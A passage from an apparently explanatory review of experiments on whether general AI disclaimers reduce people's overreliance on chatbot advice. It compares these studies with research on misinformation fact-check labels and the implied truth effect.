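The second experiment tested something closer to an ordinary disclaimer. All 198 participants, recruited online, read that AI recommendations can help reduce human error. Half also read that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased and make erroneous recommendations. On the images where the AI was wrong, the warned group made errors about 17% of the time with the AI on, compared with about 30% for the unwarned group. Once the AI was off, the rates were about 14% and 28%. The overall difference was significant (p = 0.005). The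 warning was a single vague sentence, shown once, but it apparently cut overreliance by almost half. Warned participants were also more likely to say they had noticed errors (93% vs. 82%).

Vicente and Matute then repeated the experiment with 243 new participants, using the same warning and a similar procedure, and added a group that did the whole task without AI. While the AI was on, the warned group made errors on the critical images 32% of the time and the unwarned group 35%, a difference far too small to be significant. People who worked alone made errors only 4% of the time, so participants did far worse with this AI than without it, whether or not they were warned. The difference in noticing errors also nearly disappeared, at 85% in the warned group and 81% in the unwarned group.

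The paper still counts the third experiment as a partial success because of what happened after the AI was switched off. The unwarned group continued to make the AI's mistake on 24% of the critical images, significantly more than the 6% among people who had never had its help. The warned group made it on 15%, which was not significantly different from 6%. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not significant either, so the experiment doesn't show that the warning made people less likely to absorb the AI's bias, though it may well have helped a little.

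### A survey on medical advice, and a review

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, to judge 15 chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain and rashes. For the seven answers with a disclaimer, between 50% and 89% of people said they would seek a second opinion, compared with 41% to about 88% for the eight without one. The paper describes the effect of disclaimers as mixed and warns against depending on them.

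This is weak evidence about the effect of disclaimers. The researchers did not show the same answer with and without a disclaimer, so its effect can't be separated from the effects of the symptom, the tone and the quality of the advice. One answer said that heartburn was never dangerous and should be ignored, then added that this was no substitute for a professional opinion. About 89% of people wanted a second opinion on it, but only 11% thought the advice was accurate, so they had enough reason to want one without the disclaimer. An AI system wrote the disclaimers, and their wording varied. Everyone saw the answers in the same order, and the study recorded what people said they would do rather than their actual behavior.

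Some of the survey's figures also conflict. The answer that prompted the least interest in a second opinion still had 41% of respondents agreeing that they would seek one. According to the paper, no answer without a disclaimer had more than 21% neutral responses or 16% disagreement, which leaves more than a fifth of respondents unaccounted for.

Blanchard and colleagues conclude in their review that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. That is a fair description, but only three of the 18 studies in the review's main table tested a general warning or disclaimer: the medical student trial, the trickle-down experiments, and an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which warnings reduced overreliance in some settings. The table doesn't include the classroom experiment or the three experiments on tissue images. Adding them would make the evidence more mixed, but not much stronger.

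### Why the results conflict

The table puts the main experiments side by side. The figures measure different things, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Experiment | When people saw the warning | Could they spot an error? | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kıyak and colleagues | With the AI's feedback | No error to spot | 15.3% switched | 15.9% switched |
| Spearing and colleagues, first experiment | After the article | With difficulty | Persuaded by the article | No significant change |
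| Bo and colleagues | In every answer | With difficulty | Lost 0.14 marks | Lost 0.05 marks |
| Vicente and Matute, first experiment | Before the task | Easily | 29% errors | 13% errors ("20% wrong") |
| Vicente and Matute, second experiment | Before the task | Easily | 30% errors | 17% errors |
| Vicente and Matute, third experiment | Before the task | Easily | 35% errors | 32% errors |

A warning that comes after the advice may be too late, because people have already taken in the argument. That could explain the null result with the trickle-down article. People may also forget a warning shown once at the start and need to see it with every answer. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, suggest something like this to explain why their warning had so little effect.

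Across four small experiments, 131 people classified abstract shapes or distinguished real photographs from AI-generated ones. They did this alone and then, on another day, with advice from a pretend AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, fell to 45%, and then recovered. Beforehand, some participants were told to use the advice but remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. The others were told that the AI was very good but might make some errors.

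The cautioned group accepted 44% of the wrong advice, compared with 46% in the other group. The cautioned group also benefited slightly less from correct advice. The other group had also heard about possible errors, so the study compared a strong warning with a mild one, and the strong warning had almost no additional effect. Peters and Scharlau see a parallel with chatbot disclaimers and cite a 2024 study by Metzger and colleagues in which a disclaimer shown before a conversation did not change people's attitudes to a chatbot's output.

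The classroom experiment has been cited as evidence that a continuous warning might work better, but its result was not significant. The medical students also saw their warning next to the AI's advice, and it had no effect on their decisions. A single warning before the task seemed to work in two of the three tissue experiments. Timing may matter, but it doesn't explain which warnings worked, and none of these experiments tested the same warning at different times. People would also be more likely to start ignoring a warning that appeared in every answer, and a single session is too short to show this.

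Both direct tests of "ChatGPT can make mistakes" found no effect, perhaps because the sentence is too vague. Respondents to Kelley and colleagues' survey disliked that kind of wording and preferred a plain instruction to double-check, but the second half of ChatGPT's disclaimer already includes one.

Fuller explanations seem to lower trust more than a one-line warning does. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 500 US adults. One group saw only the usual one-line warning at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The others first read a series of cards, each describing a risk of AI and showing a health conversation in which it occurred. They had to spend at least five seconds on each card and rate how important it was. Those who saw the cards rated their trust in AI for health information at 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for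 those who saw only the one-line warning. Trust was lower still when the cards described risks specific to health. Explaining the technical causes of the risks made no clear further difference.

The cards did not significantly change people's confidence in judging when to use AI, which averaged 3.85 out of 5 with the cards and 3.97 in the other group. They did make people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions and for help with living with an impairment, but not for emotional companionship. Zhou and colleagues had no group without a warning, so they couldn't measure the effect of the standard warning by itself, and they measured attitudes, not reliance. Few people would also be willing to read a series of cards before asking a simple health question.

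In the trickle-down experiments, both of the longer explanations lowered trust, but neither significantly reduced the article's influence. So there is fairly good evidence that a better warning text lowers trust in AI, but little evidence that it makes people follow bad advice less often.

Telling people how accurate a system is might affect their reliance more than an explanation would. Vicente and Matute cite work by Kim and Song in which people accepted fewer AI recommendations after learning the system's accuracy, whether the researchers described it as 80% accuracy or a 20% error rate. Companies would struggle to give an honest figure for a general chatbot, though, because its error rate for spelling is very different from its error rate for court cases. Wording also can't explain why the second and third tissue experiments had different results, since they used identical warnings.

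The explanation that best fits the results is that a general warning prompts people to look more carefully, which only helps if they can recognise a mistake. Suppose a chatbot adds up a restaurant bill and gets £94 when the four items plainly come to about £70. Someone who has just read a warning may glance at the figures and catch the error. But if the chatbot gives the wrong interval between two doses of a medicine, the answer will still seem fine to them however carefully they read it.

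As with the restaurant bill, anyone who ignored the label on the tissue images and looked at the cells could get nearly every answer right. The trickle-down article was harder to check, and Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers who distrusted it may not have known enough about economics to find the flaws. The shapes and photographs fall in between, because participants working alone did better than chance but were far from reliable. The warning did almost nothing in those experiments. The classroom experiment fits this pattern less well, because the question was hard and the disclaimer may still have helped. However, the students had lecture notes to check against, and most of the other experiments offered nothing similar.

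If this is right, a general warning helps most with the errors people are best able to catch without one. Readers can't spot many of the mistakes that make chatbots risky, such as an invented reference or an outdated legal deadline, just by looking at the answer. For those mistakes, a warning helps only if it gets people to open another source, and hardly any of these experiments gave people a source to open or recorded whether they did. The experiments mostly tested whether a warning makes people think harder, so they provide little evidence about whether it makes them check.

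Even this explanation doesn't fully fit the third tissue experiment, where the errors were just as visible but the warning had almost no effect while the AI was on. People may need to be able to see the error for a general warning to work, but that isn't enough.

A warning can't do much for people who already ignore the AI's advice, as the medical students may well have done. Their low rate of switching to the AI's diagnosis may also be partly due to the experiment's design, since they had committed to their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. People who ask a chatbot a question usually don't write down their own answer first, so they have less to defend. In the tissue experiments, the AI's label appeared together with the image, and unwarned participants followed incorrect labels about twice as often as the medical students switched.

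But low reliance explains only that one trial. People in Peters and Scharlau's experiments accepted almost half of the wrong advice, so they had plenty of room to improve, but they hardly did. Of the three tissue experiments, the warning helped least in the one where unwarned people relied on the AI most.

Chance could explain why the second and third tissue experiments got different results, without any theory about wording, timing or visible errors. The experiments had the same authors, warning and recruitment platform, and almost the same task. Their procedures differed mainly in a note about whether the AI was on or off. Yet with the AI on, one found a gap of about 13 percentage points between warned and unwarned people, and the other a gap of three. If a warning has a modest effect and each experiment has about 100 people per group, some experiments will find a large difference and others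 almost none. Across all participants, warned people made errors on the critical images about 24% of the time and unwarned people about 32%. That is probably a better estimate than either result alone, though it comes from a task in which the warning filled its own screen and the right answer was in plain sight.

A small line under a chat box would presumably have less effect, and a small effect would be very hard to detect. Suppose the standard disclaimer reduced the share of people who follow a piece of wrong advice from 15% to 12%. If each person made one decision, a trial would need about 2,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. None of these experiments was close to that size. A company with hundreds of millions of users might still find such a reduction worthwhile, since the line costs almost nothing to display, as long as it doesn't make people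 reject good advice just as often.

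## Do warned users reject only the wrong answers?

A warning can lead people to follow fewer wrong answers only because they follow fewer answers overall. That would look like a success in a trial that measures only how often people accept wrong advice.

### What blanket caution costs

Suppose a user follows the AI a share *f* of the time and otherwise goes with their own answer. The AI is right with probability *p*, and the user's own answers are right half the time. Then:

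accuracy = *f* × *p* + (1 − *f*) × 0.5

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time (*p* = 0.8), and a user follows 90% of its answers (*f* = 0.9) and is right half the time on the rest. The user's accuracy is 0.72 + 0.05, or 77%. If a warning makes the user warier of every answer, so that *f* falls to 0.7, accuracy drops to 0.56 + 0.15, or 71%, which is six more mistakes per hundred questions.

The result is different if the warning affects only the wrong answers. Say the user still follows 90% of the right answers but only 50% of the wrong ones. Out of 80 right answers, they follow 72 and get half of the other eight right on their own, for 76 correct. Out of 20 wrong answers, they follow ten and get half of the other ten right, for five more correct. Accuracy rises to 81%.

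If the AI is right with probability *p* and the user's own answers are right with probability *q*, each percentage point added to *f*, the share of AI answers the user follows, changes accuracy by *p* − *q* of a point. Following the AI less often, whether or not it is right, therefore helps only when the AI is less accurate than the user. For a user who is right half the time, cutting *f* from 0.9 to 0.7 raises accuracy from 41% to 43% if the AI is right 40% of the time, but lowers it by nine points if the AI is right 95% of the time. So a warning that only makes people generally warier becomes more harmful as models improve.

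Real warnings probably fall somewhere between these extremes and reduce reliance on wrong answers somewhat more than on right ones. The difference has to be large for a warning to be worth having. An AI that is right 80% of the time gives four right answers for every wrong one, so a warning has to reduce reliance on wrong answers more than four times as much as on right ones. If it made people reject an extra 5% of the right answers, it would have to make them reject more than an extra 20% of the wrong ones. For an AI that is right 95% of the time, the reduction has to be more than 19 times as large for wrong answers as for right ones.

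Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prove a similar result for decisions with two options, such as granting or refusing a loan. Their version is stricter because overriding the AI means choosing the opposite, so every override of a correct recommendation is a mistake. They also calculate how often a person must follow the AI to have any chance of being more accurate than it is. The person must follow it more than 40% of the time if it is right 70% of the time, and more than 80% of the time if it is right 90% of the time. In the second case, even someone who overrode every wrong recommendation and no correct ones would override the AI only 10% of the time.

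Accuracy alone can also hide how a warning changed people's reliance on an AI. In one of Schoeffer and colleagues' examples, people follow 50% of the recommendations of an AI that is right 70% of the time, and they make the right decision half the time. Two different design changes each raise their accuracy to 60%. With the first, people follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. With the second, they follow 90%, and the 10% they reject are all correct.

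The formula above treats all mistakes as equally serious and ignores the user's time. It also assumes that the user is as likely to be right when the AI is wrong as when the AI is right. In practice, a question the AI gets wrong may well be hard for the user too, so rejecting a wrong answer often helps less than the formula implies. It can also help more, as in the tissue-image experiments, where people working alone rarely made a mistake on the images the AI got wrong.

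The most important assumption for disclaimers is what users do after they reject an answer. If the AI is right 80% of the time, and users who reject an answer look it up in a good source and are then right 95% of the time, cutting *f* from 0.9 to 0.7 raises accuracy from 81.5% to 84.5%. A general warning could therefore help people who can't tell which answers are wrong, as long as it leads them to check rather than guess.

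### How people treat advice without a warning

How much a warning can help also depends on how much people overrely on AI in the first place. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on subjects from skin lesions to fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 77% of the time. When its answer differed from a person's, the person adopted it in 34% of cases where the AI was right and 20% of cases where it was wrong. People had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but they mostly kept their own answers.

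The advice correctly disagreed with people in 21% of all cases and incorrectly in 13%. People missed good advice in about 14 of every 100 decisions, while bad advice misled them in about three. A warning could have prevented at most those three mistakes, and if it also made people more likely to reject good advice, it could easily have caused more mistakes than it prevented.

Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure in which a person and the AI answer separately and, if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The tiebreakers rejected wrong AI answers 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received the AI's advice directly, but they sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right. The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, although it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.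 Decisions can therefore improve even when people accept more wrong answers, if they also accept enough additional right ones.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found the same imbalance on a smaller scale. Teams answering questions failed to use correct AI help 3.9% of the time, while incorrect help misled them 1.7% of the time. That second rate rose above 10% when two AI systems gave the same wrong answer.

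Chatbot users often have no answer of their own to defend, so these results don't show that underreliance is the bigger problem for chatbots in general.

### A disclaimer on law-school questions and jars of beans

For chatbots, the most useful evidence comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025), which measured both kinds of mistake, accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice. The study recruited 400 people in the US through Prolific. Each person answered two logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two glass jars. They answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Correct answers earned a small bonus.

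The researchers prepared the advice beforehand so that half of the LSAT advice was right and half was wrong. For the jars, the suggested number ranged from far too low to far too high. A quarter of the participants saw plain advice. Another quarter saw the same advice followed by a fixed disclaimer, "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem," with the explanation that the model might not know the full context. Of the other two groups, one saw advice with uncertain words highlighted, and the other saw an argument that did not state the answer.

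Bo and colleagues left out responses where the person already agreed with the advice, then calculated three figures. Relative LLM reliance is the share of helpful advice that people followed. Relative self-reliance is the share of unhelpful advice that they rejected. The appropriate reliance ratio divides the rate at which people followed helpful advice by the rate at which they followed unhelpful advice:

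ratio = relative LLM reliance ÷ (1 − relative self-reliance)

A ratio of 1 means people followed good and bad advice equally often, and a higher ratio means they followed good advice more often.

In the jar task, people could move their answers part of the way towards the suggested number, so the researchers repeated the calculation with three definitions of following: moving at all, moving more than halfway, and moving almost all the way.

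| Task | Version of the advice | Followed helpful advice | Rejected unhelpful advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | Plain | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| LSAT | Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| LSAT | Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| LSAT | Answer not stated | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |
| Jars, moved at all | Plain | 91% | 15% | 1.07 |
| Jars, moved at all | Disclaimer | 91% | 22% | 1.17 |
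| Jars, moved more than halfway | Plain | 80% | 39% | 1.32 |
| Jars, moved more than halfway | Disclaimer | 74% | 47% | 1.38 |
| Jars, moved almost all the way | Plain | 47% | 68% | 1.45 |
| Jars, moved almost all the way | Disclaimer | 39% | 79% | 1.91 |

On the LSAT questions, people who saw plain advice hardly distinguished good from bad, following 66% of the helpful advice and 56% of the unhelpful advice. With the disclaimer, those figures were 71% and 44%. The disclaimer improved the ratio significantly (p = 0.04), and neither of the other designs did. This is the best result for a general warning in any of these experiments, because people rejected more bad advice without rejecting more good advice. The paper also credits the disclaimer with reducing underreliance, but the five-point rise in following helpful advice could easily be chance (p = 0.2).

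The disclaimer didn't significantly improve the ratio for the jars under any of the three definitions. Under the strictest definition, people rejected significantly more of the unhelpful advice (p = 0.02) but also seemed to use less of the helpful advice. The ratio still went up, which shows a weakness in using it to judge a warning. If a chatbot gave helpful advice 80 times out of 100, the disclaimer would, at those rates, make people reject about two more pieces of unhelpful advice and about six more of helpful advice. In the LSAT experiment, good and bad advice were equally common, so caution did less harm than it would with a chatbot that is usually right.

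Leaving out the final answer produced a clearer trade-off. For the jars, people rejected 43% of the unhelpful advice instead of 15%, but they followed only 67% of the helpful advice instead of 91%. These figures count any movement as following the advice.

It is unclear why the disclaimer worked on the LSAT questions but not on the chickpea-counting task. Bo and colleagues suggest that it added just enough friction to stop people accepting LSAT advice out of habit. It may also matter that an LSAT question contains everything needed to test an argument, while nobody can count chickpeas hidden behind others. That would fit the idea that general warnings help when people can recognise a mistake by looking harder. However, people who saw the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as those who didn't. The researchers had asked participants not to use outside sources, so anyone who wanted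 to "verify this information" could only think about it again.

The LSAT result needs repeating with more questions. Each participant answered only two, and another pair might have given a different result. Judging from the overall figures, each group had only about 64 responses in which correct advice could have rescued a wrong answer, so a five-point difference amounts to about three responses. The researchers also made 12 comparisons of the ratio, and only this one was significant. If none of the designs had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one significant result. The true risk is somewhat lower because the three sets of jar results use the same answers and the researchers registered their analysis plan in advance.

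Better reliance also didn't lead to detectably better answers. Across all four groups, LSAT accuracy rose from 36% before the advice to 46% afterwards, with no significant differences between groups. It would have reached 62% if everyone had correctly chosen whether to follow the advice. The typical participant finished in under ten minutes, so the experiment can't show how people respond to the disclaimer after seeing it for months. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed disclaimer to work best for new users or in short, occasional conversations.

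Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, before and after the advice. On the LSAT questions, across all groups, confidence rose more when people followed bad advice or rejected good advice than when they chose correctly (p = 0.02). Warnings that depend on people checking when they feel unsure may therefore not prompt those who most need to check.

The disclaimer did somewhat better here too. Among people who followed the LSAT advice, only those shown the disclaimer gained significantly less confidence from bad advice than from good advice (p = 0.04). The disclaimer had no such effect for the jars. All three designs made people rate the advice as less helpful, so even a disclaimer that improves reliance may have a drawback for the company that displays it.

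### Telling people to stay sceptical

In Peters and Scharlau's four experiments with shapes and photographs, telling people to stay cautious hardly changed how often they accepted wrong advice. The researchers also measured performance with d′, a measure from signal detection theory of how well someone can tell two categories apart.

For the photographs, d′ compares how often a person calls a fake photograph fake (the hit rate) with how often they call a real one fake (the false-alarm rate):

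d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who says "fake" for 84% of the fakes and 16% of the real photographs has a d′ of about 2. Someone who says "fake" for 60% of both has a d′ of zero, because their answers don't depend on whether the photograph is real. Becoming more suspicious of every photograph would raise both percentages without necessarily improving d′.

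Participants' average d′ was 0.95 when they worked alone and 1.83 with the AI's advice, so the AI helped them a lot overall. The gain was 0.85 for people who had heard the sceptical instruction and 0.89 for the others. Peters and Scharlau also analysed right and wrong advice separately. Wrong advice lowered d′ by 0.64 in the sceptical group and 0.68 in the other, a difference small enough to be chance. Right advice raised it by about 1.4 in the sceptical group and 1.5 in the other, and that difference was more reliable.

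Only one of the four experiments, the laboratory version with shapes, showed the benefit the researchers expected. The online version with the same shapes tended toward the opposite result. With photographs, the instruction made no difference online and, if anything, did slight harm in the laboratory. Each experiment had so few participants that the single positive result may well be due to chance.

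When the AI's advice differed from their earlier answer, participants switched to it about 74% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong, and these rates were almost identical with and without the instruction. People who reported more trust in the AI gained more from its correct advice but also lost more from its errors, while people who reported more distrust gained less and lost less. This is consistent with the idea that general suspicion leads people to accept fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones, although correlations can't show which caused which.

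In a small study of Estonian high-school students, those who read about ChatGPT's limitations rejected more of its right solutions, but not clearly more of its wrong ones. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested 36 students on eight maths puzzles, each with a solution from ChatGPT. Half the solutions were wrong. Some students first spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, while the others read only a short general introduction. Those who read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong solutions, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. They also rejected 37% of the right solutions, compared with 19%, a significant difference (p = 0.025).

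The groups had only 17 and 19 students, so the exact figures don't mean much. When students took longer to decide, they tended to accept fewer wrong solutions but also to reject more right ones, so they were more sceptical but not obviously better at judging. In 47 of the 69 cases where students rejected a wrong solution, they then chose another wrong answer, even though the researchers had removed ChatGPT's answer from the options. They chose correctly only about a third of the time, less than the assumed rate of half for people working by themselves.

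Raees and Papangelis found similarly mixed results for other ways of improving reliance. Several interventions in the studies they reviewed had no effect on appropriate reliance or reduced it.

### When underreliance is worth accepting

Some researchers think preventing overreliance should still come first, because accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) makes this argument about people who use a chatbot while caring for patients. A user who acts on an incorrect answer may give a patient the wrong dose, while being too cautious is usually safe. If so, a warning could be worth having even if it lowers the share of answers that users get right.

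Suppose people who reject a chatbot's answer about a dose phone a pharmacist instead. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time, a warning that makes people reject 20 more answers in every 100 at random will cause 16 unnecessary calls and prevent four wrong doses. The warning is worthwhile if a wrong dose is more than four times as bad as an unnecessary call, which it plainly is. If the chatbot is right 99% of the time, the warning will cause 99 unnecessary calls for each wrong dose it prevents. Many people would still accept that for a dangerous drug, but not for a vitamin.

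This reasoning depends on there being a safe alternative, which isn't always the case. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024), which is mainly about overreliance, gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, with potentially fatal results. If a chatbot correctly tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, and a disclaimer persuades them to wait and see, they could die. Caution is safe only if it leads people to get help or look the answer up, rather than do nothing.

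The right balance between overreliance and underreliance also depends on what the person wants from the AI. Bo and colleagues point out that overreliance in education can stop students from developing skills, so a student might benefit from ignoring a correct answer and working through the problem. They also suggest that avoiding underreliance may become the priority if AI begins to outperform people.

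## What have warning labels on misinformation shown?

A warning that identifies wrong answers can help people reject them without also rejecting correct ones, but a line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" doesn't identify any. Fact-check labels on social media are more specific. When professional fact-checkers find a post false or misleading, the platform marks it with a notice such as "Disputed". Researchers have tested these labels for about a decade, on far more people than have been in trials of AI disclaimers.

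Suppose fact-checkers label 60% of the false posts on a site and, by mistake, 2% of the true ones. A reader who thought a post had a 50% chance of being true should lower that to about 3% after seeing a label on it. A disclaimer that appears under every answer doesn't help the reader tell which answers are false.

### Labels on particular posts

The evidence that labels work is fairly strong. *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (Martel and Rand, 2023) reviewed earlier research and concluded that labels reduce both belief in misinformation and its spread, though the size of the effect depends on the label and the content of the post. Their later paper, *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (2024), pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Participants judged true and false news posts, and some saw warning labels on a high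 proportion of the false ones. The labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and sharing of them by 24.7%. Among participants who distrusted fact-checkers most, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%.

These reductions are relative, so most people who would have believed a false headline without a label still believe it with one. If 30 people in 100 would have believed the headline, a 27.6% reduction leaves about 22 who still do.

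Figures from the platforms are consistent with this but harder to interpret. According to *Fact-checking works*, by the fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, Meta reports that at least 53% of European Facebook and Instagram users who are about to share a false post decide against it when they see a fact-checker's warning. Some of them might have decided against sharing after seeing any pop-up, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how many.

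Results also vary between experiments. Zhang, for example, found that two kinds of Twitter label had no direct effect on how credible people found a post with misinformation about immigration, or on whether they meant to share it.

### A general warning against specific labels

Facebook began labelling some stories "Disputed" in December 2016, and in April 2017 it put tips for spotting false news at the top of people's feeds. *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches in an experiment with 2,994 Americans in May 2017.

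All participants except a control group, which saw no headlines, rated the accuracy of six false and three true political headlines from 1 ("Not at all accurate") to 4 ("Very accurate"). Some first read a general warning modelled on Facebook's tips. Some saw labels under four of the false headlines, which read either "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact" or "Rated false by Snopes.com and PolitiFact". Others saw both the warning and the labels, or neither.

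The table shows how each type of warning changed the average rating when people saw no other type. True headlines never had a label, so the last column shows whether labels on false headlines affected belief in the true ones.

| Type of warning | Change for false headlines | Change for true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| "Disputed" labels | −0.24 | +0.06 (not significant) |
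| "Rated false" labels | −0.34 | +0.03 (not significant) |

Without a warning, people rated false headlines as at least somewhat accurate 29% of the time. That fell to 19% with a "Disputed" label and 16% with a "Rated false" label. A general warning had about a quarter of the effect of the "Rated false" label. It also lowered belief in true headlines more than in false ones, though that difference could be chance.

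As with AI advice, general suspicion does more harm when most of the information is true. If 90 out of 100 headlines are true, these drops add up to more than 13 times as much lost belief in the true headlines as in the false ones.

The general warning didn't make the "Rated false" labels more effective. However, the labels seem to have reduced the warning's harm, since among people who saw them, the warning had almost no effect on belief in true headlines. Perhaps seeing specific headlines labeled false gave people less reason to doubt the rest. This finding is a secondary result and needs repeating.

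The comparison somewhat favours the labels, because people saw a label immediately before rating the headline and the general warning earlier. The general warning was also a set of tips, longer and more practical than the line under a chat box. Neither label measurably reduced people's stated willingness to share a headline, which is less encouraging than Martel and Rand's pooled result.

Specific responses also seem to work better against conspiracy beliefs. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs* pooled 56 samples and found an average effect of only 0.16 standard deviations. Effects could exceed 0.3 when researchers followed several recommendations, including fact-checking the conspiracy claims and tailoring the material to particular beliefs.

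### Doubting accurate information

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, looked for the same side effect among 6,127 participants in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Most participants saw two posts on a mock Facebook page. The posts contained fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, and there were two versions of each. Everyone then rated the accuracy of two false statements and three true ones on a four-point scale.

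In the US, a fact-check that focused on the politician behind a claim lowered belief in false statements by 0.35 points, but also in true ones by 0.11. News coverage of misinformation lowered belief in both by nearly the same amount, 0.14 points for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. In Poland, most interventions lowered belief in true statements, and only the fact-checks clearly lowered belief in false ones. In Hong Kong, none of the effects was significant.

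Hoes and colleagues also calculated discernment, the gap between people's accuracy ratings for the true statements and for the false ones. Only the fact-checks improved discernment, and only in the US. One version of the news coverage made it worse in Poland. When the researchers surveyed the American participants again a week later, all the effects had disappeared.

In the paper, tips for spotting fake news, which most resemble Clayton and colleagues' general warning, lowered belief in false statements by 0.14 points in the US but didn't significantly lower belief in true statements in any of the three countries. The abstract's claim that all the interventions damaged belief in factual information is therefore too strong. A general warning may make people doubt accurate information, but it doesn't always do so.

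People may not need to be more suspicious of news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 papers covering 194,438 people in 40 countries. People were good at telling true news from false, but they already leaned towards disbelief, as they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true.

Training may improve people's judgment without this side effect. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation* (2026) re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people on games and videos that teach people to recognise manipulation. Participants got better at telling reliable news from unreliable news without becoming more suspicious of everything. But these games and videos teach a skill, which a one-line disclaimer doesn't do.

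### The implied truth effect

If a site labels some false stories, readers may assume that someone has checked the unlabelled stories and found them true. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named this side effect in *The Implied Truth Effect* and showed that it can follow from sensible reasoning.

Suppose a reader thinks a headline is true with probability *p*, and that fact-checkers have checked it with probability *c*. If fact-checkers never make mistakes and label everything they find to be false, the headline can lack a label because it is true, or because it is false and nobody has checked it. So:

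probability that an unlabelled headline is true = *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*))

If *p* and *c* are both 50%, the answer is 67%. Pennycook and colleagues' fuller model, which allows for mistakes by fact-checkers, still predicts that belief in unlabelled headlines will rise.

In the first of two studies, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no labels, while the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. The group without labels rated false headlines as accurate 22.0% of the time. The group with labels did so 18.7% of the time for labeled false headlines and 22.9% of the time for unlabeled ones. It also rated true headlines as accurate slightly more often, 54.2% of the time compared with 53.0% in the group without labels.

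These effects are tiny, but Pennycook and colleagues thought many people might have missed or misunderstood the label. In their second study, they stamped "FALSE" in red across the picture and asked 1,568 people whether they would consider sharing each headline. This time, three quarters of the false headlines had a stamp. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamped on three quarters of the true headlines.

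| Would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headline with a stamp | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False headline without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headline with a stamp | – | – | 46.0% |
| True headline without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

When people saw only "FALSE" stamps, they became more willing to share false headlines that had no stamp. Adding "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed the effect, presumably because people could then tell that nobody had checked the unstamped headlines. When asked what a missing stamp meant, 38% of people who saw only "FALSE" stamps said that fact-checkers had verified the headline, compared with 16% of those who saw both kinds.

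Whether labels do more good than harm therefore depends on what share of false headlines get one. If labeling lowers sharing of labeled false headlines by *a* points and raises sharing of unlabeled ones by *b* points, it reduces the sharing of false headlines overall only if more than *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*) of them are labeled. In the second study, *a* was 13.7 and *b* was 6.4, so labels would have to cover more than about 32% of false headlines. Pennycook and colleagues also put the threshold at about a third, but add that the effect may be smaller if people know that most headlines go unchecked.

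The evidence that labels increase belief in unlabelled false headlines is less settled than the evidence that labels work. Clayton and colleagues found no significant increase, but their estimates were about the same size as Pennycook and colleagues', and their experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size.

The same thing could well happen if only some AI answers carried a caveat, although none of these experiments tested it. The effect might even be stronger with a chatbot. Most people can guess that fact-checkers don't have time to read every post, but a chatbot produces all its answers, so users could easily assume that it has checked them all. If it warned them about a drug dose and then gave a tax deadline without comment, the deadline would seem more reliable than if the chatbot never gave warnings.

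Some of that extra trust would be justified. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time and puts a caveat on half of its wrong answers and none of its right ones. Its answers without a caveat are then right about 95% of the time. But users may overestimate how many of the wrong answers have caveats. A user who thinks nine in ten do will expect about one error in every hundred answers without a caveat, when there are about five.

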